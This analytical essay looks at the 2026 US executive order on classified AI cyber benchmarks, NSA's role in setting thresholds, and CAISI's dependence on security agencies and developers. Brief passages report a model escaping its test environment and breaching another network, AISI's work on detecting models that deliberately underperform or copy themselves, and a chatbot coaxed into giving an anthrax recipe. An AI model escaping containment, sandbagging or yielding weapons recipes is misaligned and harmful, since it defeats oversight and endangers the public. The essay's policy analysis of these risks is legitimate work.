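Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create both a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. It divides the work as follows. (The order calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

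| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified benchmark | The Treasury; NSA's director, for the Secretary of War; CISA's director, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | The National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, and NIST's director, for the Secretary of Commerce |
| Decide the threshold for a covered frontier model | NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other War Department officials "as appropriate" |
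| Design the voluntary framework | The same three departments as for the benchmark, with AI developers | The same officials as for the benchmark |

NIST's influence on the threshold is therefore indirect. It advises the departments that build the benchmark, but the section does not list it among those whom NSA's director must consult before deciding. He could still choose to consult NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, which was already testing models for cyber risks.

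The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". The order gives NSA no similar power to set thresholds for biological weapons, nuclear weapons or a model's general reliability, so CAISI and its other partners continue to handle those subjects.

The order's wording leaves some doubt about what NSA's director decides. One sentence directs officials to "determine the threshold" for covered models, and the next assigns "such a determination" to him. The most natural reading is that he sets the threshold. The framework is supposed to let developers find out whether a particular model meets the threshold, but the order does not specify who decides each case. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that he also has the power to designate models, which is probably how it would work in practice.

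Officials may share the benchmark's assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but this does not commit them to sharing the test items. A developer could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which tasks it solved or how NSA scored them.

### Thirty days and no licence

Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days may therefore end well before the public can use the model.

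The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. A developer can legally decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warned that this could leave gaps in coverage.

Although the framework is voluntary, refusing may be harder in practice. According to the research service, the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies that know this have a reason to cooperate.

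The order relies on existing appropriations. The research service found it unclear what resources would go into the benchmark and which organisations should do the technical work.

### The draft from May

An earlier version of the executive order might show whether NIST once had a larger role. The law firm Jenner & Block's guide, *New AI Executive Order*, describes technology leaders "already assembled" at the White House for a signing ceremony. Trump eventually signed the order without a ceremony, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

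The government has acknowledged that a seven-page draft of the order, dated 24 May 2026, exists, but refuses to release it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the draft includes a discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The final order takes up about two printed pages, but the draft includes officials' comments, so the difference in length does not prove that they cut anything. The official record does not show whether NIST lost a role between the draft and the order.

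### When did CAISI stop publishing its reports?

The White House had begun to control CAISI's public statements before Trump signed the order. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had taken down its announcement of the three new agreements, less than a week after publishing it, and Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Reuters, 2026).

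White House officials told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a June Wall Street Journal story (republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The same people said that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had since told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI was still evaluating models internally.

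AP is less exact about the date, reporting only that Congress began asking in August why the centre had "suddenly stopped" releasing its reports. The two accounts are consistent if publication stopped in June, but neither identifies the last report CAISI released before the halt.

AP also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which seems too broad. On 16 October 2026 CAISI, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take harmful actions nobody asked for (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The practices include restricting an agent's network access and confirming that staff have contained it before it resumes work. CAISI could evidently still publish guidance, so the halt seems to apply mainly to its findings about particular models.

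That made CAISI's work much harder for outsiders to check. Companies can learn how to run a test from a general guideline, but researchers can compare CAISI's results with their own only if CAISI publishes its assessments.

The October document is also the clearest public example of CAISI and NSA writing AI guidance together. Some outside members of a NIST consortium commented on it, and anyone can read the finished practices. Readers would need to know which agency wrote which parts to judge how much CAISI relied on NSA, as with NIST's older joint publications with NSA.

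### A framework that outsiders cannot read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but would not describe it (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classified the benchmarking process and the threshold but not the framework. Fortune reported three days later that the administration did not plan to publish it.

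Some of the companies whose models it covers knew much more, because the National Cyber Director's office had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which submitted joint edits, according to the law-firm blog Data Privacy and Security Insider. It is sensible to consult developers, since the order requires it and they know how their models work. But independent researchers and smaller companies had no equivalent chance to object, whereas NIST normally publishes draft standards for public comment.

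On 27 August NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market. He said NSA was talking to developers about the testing programme, but did not name them or confirm that any had provided an unreleased model (ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*). Earlier that month, the White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone, including NSA, can download without an agreement.

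NSA wants the models for its own work as well as for testing. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a joint task force of NSA and Cyber Command (the military's hacking and network defence force) that is studying how to put commercial models on top-secret networks. The same general leads both organisations. A former deputy commander said AI tools were becoming essential to offensive and defensive operations.

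NSA has a possible conflict of interest because its director sets the threshold, and a lower threshold would make more models eligible for early government access. There is no public evidence that he has chosen a lower threshold for that reason. The order requires limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but these would be in the unpublished framework, so outsiders don't know whether NSA may use a model in its own intelligence work after receiving it for testing.

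### The lawsuit over the framework

The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework in August and sued on 1 September. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to release it, according to Semafor. The White House argued that parts of the evaluation had to stay secret. A spokesperson added that the government would not necessarily "broadcast them to everyone" just because they were unclassified (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

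On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal on 2 November, along with an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The records included a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds and partly to protect internal deliberations, and argued that it could not release even an edited version.

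Twenty-eight of the records on the government's list are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework. Officials were apparently treating at least one model as covered, and approving who could use it, before they had finished the rules.

The lawsuit may not reveal how NSA tests models. Protect Democracy did not sue NSA, and it narrowed its request to the framework, its legal basis, the trusted partners and the terms of a related programme for sharing software flaws. Even if it obtained all of these records, they might not include any benchmark items.

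### Reasons for secrecy and reasons against it

The administration is involving security agencies mainly because some models can now find and exploit software flaws well enough to threaten important systems. When Trump signed the order, the White House said it wanted developers to share such models so that the government could protect critical infrastructure and its own networks. It denied that it was overseeing all new models and said that doing so would harm free speech and innovation.

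When the Wall Street Journal asked about CAISI, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that Trump's AI policy was a "whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. This is a fair argument for giving NSA a role, since CAISI has little money and NSA employs professional hackers. It is a much weaker argument for stopping CAISI's reports, because several agencies can work together while one of them publishes.

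The case for keeping test items secret is stronger. Publishing them would give developers the answers, and a realistic hacking exercise might also teach criminals something. Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to keep a model just below it. None of these reasons explains why the public cannot know which agencies wrote the tests or what NSA may do with the models.

Joe Allen of Protect Democracy wrote that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, without oversight from Congress or outside experts (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). This overstates the order, which rules out licensing, though the pressure on Anthropic makes his worry understandable. His objection that the government would not disclose the framework's legal basis is stronger. The record the government cited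 on that question was the withheld draft from May.

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but told PBS he was concerned that it was vague about the choice of models. Some administration officials complained to colleagues that the order asked a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Developers have their own interest in CAISI's role, since they may find a familiar civilian office easier to deal with than NSA.

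The White House's growing control is also disputed. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The other leaders Trump named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*), and none comes from NIST.

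On 8 November AP, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but only the critics' concern affects whether outsiders can trust the centre's results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice said that treating model safety as a matter for secret executive decisions could push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

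### Can CAISI check, replace or refuse NSA's benchmark?

NIST depended on NSA for Dual EC because it published a standard containing constants it could not check. The order gives the main decision on the cyber benchmark to NSA, so NIST does not have to approve anything. CAISI would become dependent in the same way if it used NSA's secret items or threshold in its own standards, but there is no public evidence that it has.

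The three tests can still show how well CAISI could judge the benchmark.

| Test | What is publicly known | What the public cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Can CAISI check it? | NIST must be consulted on the benchmark, and CAISI's agreements allow classified testing | Whether CAISI's staff have seen the items, scoring and threshold |
| Can CAISI replace it? | CAISI runs its own cyber evaluations | Whether they measure the same skills or give similar results |
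| Can CAISI refuse it? | NIST has no veto over the threshold, but the order does not require it to adopt the threshold in its standards | Whether NIST has objected, and what happened if it did |

CAISI's staff would have to see the benchmark to check it properly. If they receive only scores, they cannot tell whether a task that looks hard had an easy shortcut, or whether the threshold matches a real danger. Classified testing suggests that some of them have security clearances, but NSA would also have to agree that they need the benchmark for their work.

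CAISI does better on the second test. It had its own cyber tests and access to five developers' models before the order, so it does not need NSA to measure hacking ability in general. But it cannot replace the official threshold, because the order puts NSA's director in charge of setting it. CAISI could publish its own threshold as advice if the White House allowed it, and developers would then have two thresholds with different consequences.

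The halt to its public reports makes this alternative much less useful. Suppose CAISI rated a model as fairly harmless based on its tests, and NSA's tests put the model over the threshold. Researchers could look for the reason if both results were public, but if neither was published, they would not know that the agencies disagreed.

CAISI's freedom to refuse depends more on the White House than on NSA. According to the Wall Street Journal, Cairncross and other administration officials told CAISI to stop its reports, and there is no public evidence that NSA asked them to do this. CAISI would still have been subject to that instruction if it had more staff and understood hacking better. If CAISI thinks NSA's threshold is wrong, it can presumably tell NSA and the White House, but it would probably need the White House's permission to tell anyone else.

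## Would AI evaluation standards come to depend on agencies as cryptographic standards did?

AI evaluation standards will probably depend on agencies in some fields and not in others. In cryptography, NSA knew far more than NIST and could also gain from a hidden flaw. In AI testing, an agency usually doesn't have both the superior knowledge and the motive to mislead. The Energy Department's weapons experts know things about nuclear risk that CAISI can't learn elsewhere, but they have little to gain from a misleading test. NSA might gain from a misleading cybersecurity test, but many others can write such tests.

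### The case that they would

CAISI has a smaller budget than NIST's Computer Security Division had in 2004, when NIST handed its product-testing programme to NSA. CAISI also needs facts that its own experiments can't provide. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what a test of dangerous capabilities should specify, including the harmful outcome, who might cause it, what that person can already do, and which obstacle the model would remove.

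Intelligence agencies often know the most about what hostile groups can already do. If an agency tells CAISI that a group lacks only one skill, CAISI will sensibly test models for that skill, but it can't confirm the agency is right. In 1991, NIST relied on NSA for "classified threat assessment" for much the same reason.

NIST must also consult NSA on security standards for federal systems, and that duty could well cover a CAISI guideline on judging a model's hacking ability. Consultation alone wouldn't make NIST dependent on NSA, but it would involve an agency that has a dual mission and already sets the official threshold under the June order.

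CAISI could also adopt NSA's threshold because doing so would be easier than setting its own. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks tend to become de facto standards once most of an industry joins them. If the main developers already measure their models against NSA's threshold, CAISI would have to persuade them to follow a second one. Similarly, the X9 committee kept Dual EC's original points partly because a vendor had already built a product with them.

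### The case that they would not

When the National Bureau of Standards looked for a cipher in the 1970s, hardly anyone outside NSA could judge one. Today the people who know most about AI models work for the companies that build them. Universities and private firms also regularly publish tests.

Models are also easier to check than ciphers in one respect. Outsiders can't show that a cipher has a trapdoor without finding the weakness itself, but they can test whether a model can break into a network by building a network and having the model attack it, provided they have access to a version that won't refuse.

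AI tests wear out, too. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and developers, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which means that they learn the test instead of the skill. DES was still a federal standard 21 years after its publication, but CAISI will have to replace its tests much more often, and it can look for a different supplier each time. (This could also work against CAISI. If it can't afford to write new items, it will have to keep going back to whoever supplied the old ones.)

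| | Cryptographic standard | AI evaluation standard |
|---|---|---|
| What an agency might supply | Ciphers, constants, design advice | Test items, thresholds, threat assessments |
| What outsiders need to check it | The published design and the origin of its constants | The items and scoring, or a similar test and access to the model |
| How long the content lasts | Often decades | Until models solve the items or learn the answers |
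| How a bad choice does harm | Someone can read or forge protected data | Someone makes a wrong decision about a model |
| Who else could supply it | Few people in the 1970s, many now | Many people, except where key facts are classified |

### Nuclear weapons

The United States classifies much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon, so nobody can publish a complete test of whether an AI model would help someone build one. The Department of Energy leads the government's testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to its web page *AI*. It does this through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US weapons stockpile.

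Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had been testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment.

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic wrote that NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let the company's staff see it. The staff used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

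FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the classifier was 96% accurate and was validated on more than 300 invented prompts. If the accuracy figure comes from those prompts, the classifier got roughly a dozen wrong. NNSA confirmed which of the classifier's answers were correct.

NNSA therefore both supplied the signs and graded the answers. Anthropic could measure how often its classifier agreed with NNSA, but it could not independently tell whether NNSA was right. The company acknowledged the problem in a press release quoted by Salem (2025) in *Morning Briefing*, saying that the sensitivity of weapons information made these risks "challenging for a private company acting alone". CAISI's staff can hold clearances, but a clearance doesn't give them a weapons designer's expertise.

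Researchers can avoid the secrecy by asking a different question. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) summarises discussions between nuclear experts and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. It reports that progress was hard without highly classified information, so the Forum looked at the security of nuclear facilities and materials, including the risk of theft. A study of the same subject by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, follows an attacker from choosing a target, through planning and learning skills, to the attack itself.

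This work is useful because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material. But it can't show whether a model would help with the design, so CAISI would still need NNSA to assess that.

NNSA has no obvious use for a test that makes a dangerous model look safe. It might instead be too cautious, as NSA was when it wrote product requirements that most civilian buyers didn't need. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that physical barriers protect nuclear materials but have no equivalent in biology or cyber security, so a mistake in a nuclear test may do less damage.

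### Chemistry and biology

Most chemistry and biology is public because industry and medicine need it. Secrecy matters mainly for narrow questions, such as how to turn a toxic substance into an effective weapon or what a particular group is trying to make.

WMDP-Chem, a public benchmark of chemical knowledge, shows how much test writers can do without secret information. The experts who wrote its multiple-choice questions left out anything too sensitive to publish and asked about related or prerequisite knowledge instead. At least two experts from different organisations checked the questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, used all 408 of them. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed would get about 102 right. Even a perfect score would not prove that the model could help someone make a weapon.

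*SciHazard* (2026), a rival benchmark covering 12 disciplines, criticises WMDP and similar tests for measuring factual recall instead of realistic misuse. It also warns that the AI programs that grade written answers often lack expert knowledge and judge by superficial features. Realistic tests therefore need specialists to mark the answers as well as to write the questions, though these specialists could work at a university.

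DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published with CAISI in October 2026, is meant to be more realistic. Its 600 questions are ambiguous. A question might be how to synthesise a protein when the same process could make something useful or harmful. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale AI tested about 30 models. They generally got half the answers right, and the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

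The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale AI built the test. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes the general arrangement, in which the company writes the benchmarks and runs the technical tests, while the government supplies specialist knowledge and interprets the results. Neither has said publicly whether any of that knowledge came from a security agency.

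A private supplier isn't necessarily independent of security agencies either. Scale AI (2024) announced that it would help the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office test language models. It also works with leading developers, whose models it tests, and with the governments of South Korea (Scale AI, 2025) and Britain. If several governments use the same supplier, they may all repeat the same mistake.

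CAISI could also come to depend on Scale AI. When the partnership began, Scale AI argued that outside testing would save governments from building costly testing facilities. That is true, but NIST saved effort in a similar way by adopting NSA's elliptic curves, and it still had no elliptic-curve specialist when it needed one.

Other researchers have measured biological risk without a security agency among their named partners. Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley gave complex biology tasks to non-experts. Those with help from AI consistently did better than those who could only search the internet, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The study's design is close to what CSIS recommends, because it compares the model with tools people already have. But participants did the tasks on computers, so the study can't show how well they would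 have done in a laboratory.

### Cyber security

NSA knows about secret software flaws and foreign hacking operations that outsiders may never hear of. But it has nothing like the near-monopoly on hacking skill that it once had on cryptography.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), which outside researchers wrote with the company depthfirst, contains 430 tasks based on software vulnerabilities. Each task has three phases, in which the model analyses the flaw, demonstrates it and writes code to exploit it, making 1,290 phases in total. The score measures how much of an attacker's work the model's answer would save. The researchers found that current models don't distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests.

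Some of the tasks run in a working computer environment, where testers can check whether the model's attack code works without needing an agency to mark it. This is a big advantage over nuclear testing.

Contractors also run cyber tests. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) claims that a leading model can carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen urges the United States to invest more in this kind of work and does a lot of business with the government, so its conclusions need independent confirmation. But its index shows that a private company can build such a test.

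The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that recent models have found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Researchers with access to such models could use them to find vulnerabilities for new test items, which makes NSA's stock of secret vulnerabilities less essential.

NSA may even have something to learn from developers. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) quoted Senator Mark Warner as saying that Mythos, an Anthropic model, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during testing. Warner attributed the claim to NSA's director. It is second-hand and the test is unpublished, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the other reports of how quickly these models have improved.

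Scale AI wrote that a cyber security benchmark "requires agencies that understand offensive cyber operations". That claim is too strong for a general test of hacking skill, but it is more plausible for a test of whether a model could defeat the defences of a particular military network, since outsiders don't know what those defences are.

### Reliability, bias and loss of control

Security agencies have no special lead in testing whether a model gives correct answers. NIST has long experience of measuring technology, and in July 2026 it announced an AI Technology Evaluation that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). CAISI also works on ways to evaluate AI systems with the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's purchasing (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3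 Companies*).

Tests for bias compare how a model treats different groups of people. Test writers need suitable data about those groups and have to decide what counts as fair treatment. Knowing how to intercept communications doesn't help with either.

Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Booz Allen describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's network. NSA knows a lot about containing intruders, and it helped CAISI write October's guidance on AI agents that take harmful actions. But CAISI needs developers more than it needs NSA on loss of control, because developers have the training records and internal logs that could show why a model behaved this way.

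### Can outsiders check a secret test?

Only people with clearance and NSA's permission can examine a classified benchmark, whereas anyone can attack AES. Ropes & Gray pointed out that the benchmark's criteria won't go through the public comment process normal for federal standards. Davis Wright Tremaine added that officials could widen or narrow their reviews without telling the public.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Leaving GAO out could matter a great deal, because GAO publicly explained the problems with NIST and NSA's 1989 memorandum. GAO could still investigate if Congress asked, but it would probably have to keep much of what it found secret.

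However, anyone who runs a test has good reason to keep its items secret, since published items can end up in training data or help attackers. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepted that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

Private suppliers keep test material secret for the same reasons. Scale AI has withheld DualChem's data so that models can't learn it. For an earlier benchmark, *Fortress*, the company wrote more than 1,010 prompts to test models' safeguards and published 500. Outsiders can rerun the published prompts, and Scale AI can check whether a model does suspiciously better on them than on the rest.

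Cryptographers publish a cipher's design and keep only the key secret. In AI evaluation, test items are more like the key, because publishing them spoils them as tests. The method for choosing and scoring the items is more like the design, and there is less reason to hide it, but a classified benchmark can keep both the items and the method secret.

Scale AI could also show DualChem's questions to a sceptical Belgian chemist who promised not to share them, but NSA could not lawfully show a classified item to a chemist who lacked the right clearance.

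Outsiders can partly get around this by writing their own test and running it on the same models. If they found that NSA had designated a model that was weak at hacking as a covered frontier model and passed over a much stronger one, NSA would have to explain why. But two tests made in good faith can give different results because they measure different skills, and outsiders can only make the comparison if they know which models NSA has designated.

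### What could NSA gain from a misleading test?

The NSA both uses hacking tools and defends against them, so it could be tempted to set a low threshold to get early access to more models.

NSA could also leave out some tests. Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model counts as covered if it solves at least 55% of them. Twenty of the tasks involve a type of flaw that NSA secretly exploits. A model solves 18 of these and 40 of the other 80, so it scores 58% and is covered. Without those 20 tasks, it would score 50% and fall below the threshold, even though each remaining task is fair. NSA might want to omit them because other departments would learn from the results that models can now find these flaws, and somebody might then fix the software.

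Finally, NSA could withhold a finding. If a model found a flaw in popular software during a test, the agency could keep it for its own operations instead of telling the manufacturer. The order makes this somewhat harder by setting up a clearinghouse, run with the Treasury and CISA, to find and repair such flaws, but the clearinghouse would still depend on NSA to share what it found.

There is no documented case of NSA doing any of these things to an AI evaluation. NSA also has less reason to hide a model's abilities than it had to plant a trapdoor in Dual EC. If it knew Dual EC's secret number, it could hope that no one else did, but a dangerous model on general sale helps every attacker who can get it, including those who target the networks NSA has to protect.

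An AI evaluation has no exact counterpart to a trapdoor, because a misleading test doesn't let anyone into a model or a network. It causes harm only if somebody relies on the result, and a better test can correct the mistake.

But deliberate skewing might be harder to prove. Researchers could show mathematically that Dual EC's design allowed a trapdoor, whereas a threshold that is slightly too high looks the same whether NSA chose it dishonestly or misjudged the risk.

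### Dependence on developers

CAISI needs a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, and the developer can withdraw that agreement. NIST never needed permission to test a cipher because it had the whole design. In May 2026 Scale AI, while advertising its own services, complained that developers control what gets tested, how, and what the public learns about it. CAISI does run its own tests, but Scale AI was right that developers can refuse access.

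Developers also influence the tests themselves. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's agreement with CAISI as collaborative work on testing Microsoft's models and assessing their safeguards. CAISI gains from Microsoft's knowledge, but a company has an obvious interest in the results of tests on its own models.

Staffing is also a problem, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. Some officials thought the White House forced out CAISI's new director in April because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer, according to the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. If CAISI hires from developers, its staff may favor their former employers, or it may face hostility from those companies' opponents.

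More money would solve only part of this problem. Britain's counterpart to CAISI, the AI Security Institute, says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams and designs its own tests. It still needed an agreement with Microsoft to work on the company's models.

Even NSA depends on developers. In June 2026 parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between the government and Anthropic (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Ten days earlier, after the government imposed export controls, Anthropic had said it would disable Mythos 5 and another top model for all its customers (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government could evidently restrict a product, but that power doesn't secure a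 company's willing help with a test. According to ExecutiveGov, a directive that month told defence and intelligence agencies to use several suppliers to avoid relying too heavily on one.

Agencies can partly offset CAISI's reliance on developers. They have secure facilities and specialist staff, and a company may find it harder to refuse the government's security officials than a small office with no legal powers. In NNSA's work with Anthropic, for example, its staff tested the model themselves instead of accepting the company's assurances.

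But agencies can add a second dependence. NSA wants to buy the models it tests, so it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with their developers. If it deals with developers directly and keeps its test items and results secret, CAISI will depend on developers for the models and on NSA for the tests. Agencies probably do more good than harm in testing models for nuclear risks, where CAISI has no good alternative. In cyber security they could easily do more harm than good, because CAISI already has its own tests and agreements with developers.

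### How likely is dependence in each field?

| Field | Likely dependence on agencies | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | The agency holds classified facts and may also have to mark the answers | High |
| Chemistry and biology | Moderate, mainly for threat assessments and the most sensitive items | Most of the science is public, and outsiders already write tests | Medium |
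| Cyber security: measuring ability | Low | Developers, companies and academics can write tests and check the answers | Medium to high |
| Cyber security: setting thresholds | Possibly high | NSA sets the official threshold, and its reasons may stay secret | Low |
| Reliability and bias | Very low | Agencies have no special knowledge | High |
| Loss of control | Low, though dependence on developers is high | Developers hold the models and most of the records | Medium |

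The judgement on cyber thresholds is the least certain because it depends on what CAISI does next. CAISI could keep using its own tests and treat NSA's threshold as one opinion among several. But it has little money, and the White House has told it to stop publishing its assessments. If it writes NSA's threshold into its own guidance without seeing how NSA chose it, it will repeat NIST's mistake with Dual EC, in a field where many people outside NSA could have advised it.

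## What would let an AI evaluation body check what an agency gives it?

No single remedy would let CAISI check, replace and refuse the technical content it gets from security agencies. Money and skilled staff would mainly help it check and replace that content. Its ability to refuse depends more on the law and on whether a government will tolerate a civilian office that disagrees with its security agencies.

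### What money bought in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is the best test of what a larger budget can do. It has about £66 million a year (roughly $88 million), according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. That is between eight and nine times what CAISI gets. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million.

A May 2026 New York Times report, republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the institute's staff at roughly 100, including weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute, counted more than 100 technical staff alone.

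AISI's staff can do a lot without an agency's help. The institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that they had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. They had also built a benchmark for early signs that a model can copy itself, and tried out ways of detecting a model that deliberately performs badly in tests. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published findings six days later.

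AISI also publishes free software for running evaluations and a report on trends in AI capabilities, but it withholds details that could help an attacker. Its staff got a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax while a New York Times reporter was visiting, and the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. The recipe had to stay secret, but the case for hiding the chatbot's name is weaker once its developer has fixed the fault.

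Money did not guarantee AISI access to models. In September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that has kept the US testing framework secret. AISI had already gone without Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had not given to anyone outside the United States.

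The US government reversed its policy in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about its permanence (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). CAISI would be in a better position with the same budget because the leading developers are American, but it would still need their consent.

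### AISI and GCHQ

Funding has not distanced AISI from Britain's security agencies, where some of its staff used to work. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, became its interim director in autumn 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser, took over the following August and Beaumont returned to GCHQ.

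The institute and GCHQ also work together:

- Both are partners in a laboratory for AI security research, alongside universities and the Ministry of Defence's research arm (Security Matters lists the members).
- AISI runs exercises and briefings with what Beaumont called "national security partners".
- In October 2026 the government asked AISI, GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department to develop ways of containing AI agents that cause harm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

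None of this makes AISI dependent on GCHQ. An institute with 100 specialists can tell GCHQ that a test is poor and write a better one, and former GCHQ staff may be the most likely to notice what the agency has left out. But a director who expects to return to GCHQ has less reason to challenge it. There is no public account of which tests GCHQ has contributed to, if any, or of AISI ever rejecting its advice.

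The budget has therefore probably made AISI both less dependent and a stronger partner. AISI can check and replace ordinary tests of hacking or biological knowledge. If GCHQ tells it what a foreign hacking group can do, it can check that claim little better than CAISI could, since neither body intercepts communications. Nobody outside government can tell whether AISI is free to refuse.

AISI's place in government has changed too. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that AISI would move there. The Cabinet Office is civilian, but it serves the prime minister directly, so the move raises a milder form of the worry about CAISI's staff reporting to the White House. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's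 AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Such departures would harm AISI because its independence depends on its specialists.

### Contractors and committees in Europe

A body that lacks specialists can buy technical content from outsiders. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for the most capable models, can evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It has also sought contractors to build tests for dangers such as cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The EU has no signals intelligence agency, so it has more reason than the United States to look elsewhere for technical content.

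Contracts help with the test of replacement, but they help with checking only if the AI Office employs people who can tell good work from bad. Without such people, it can't check a contractor's work any more than it can an agency's. A contractor may also work for the developers whose models it tests, as Scale AI does. The AI Office could reduce both problems by hiring two contractors to assess the same risk and comparing their results, but it would have to pay twice.

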